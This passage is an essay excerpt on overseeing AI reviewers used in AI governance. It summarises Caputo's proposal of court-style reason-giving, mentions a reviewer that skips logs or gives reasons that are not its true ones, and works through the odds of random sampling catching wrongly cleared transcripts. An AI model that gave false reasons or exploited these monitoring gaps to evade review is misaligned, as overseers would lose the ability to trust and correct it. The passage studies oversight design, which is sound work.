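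In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, suggests borrowing from how courts oversee expert government agencies. Judges often can't tell whether a technical decision was correct, but they can check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons instead of inventing plausible ones afterwards. He thinks people could also require AI systems that help with governance to give reasons and follow set procedures. An AI reviewer might have to list every log it read and point to the lines that led it to clear a job.

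These requirements would catch a reviewer that had skipped half the logs. They protect less well against one that reads everything but misunderstands it, and a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its answer. Caputo hopes that methods for examining a model's internal workings could eventually let people understand its reasons better than they understand a human official's. Until then, his other advice is safer. He would let AI help decide where to direct scarce testing resources and have people approve very large changes, but he suggests that critical risk thresholds may need to stay under substantial human control.

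People can also check the AI reviewer by sampling what it clears. At Anthropic, software chooses the roughly 50 transcripts that reach people each week, so reading them reveals little about what it wrongly dismissed. If staff also read 50 randomly chosen cleared transcripts each week, they would read 2,600 in a year. If the software wrongly cleared one transcript in 1,000, that year's sample would have about a 93 per cent chance of including at least one such mistake, though staff would still have to recognise it. At one in a million, the chance would be about 0.25 per cent.
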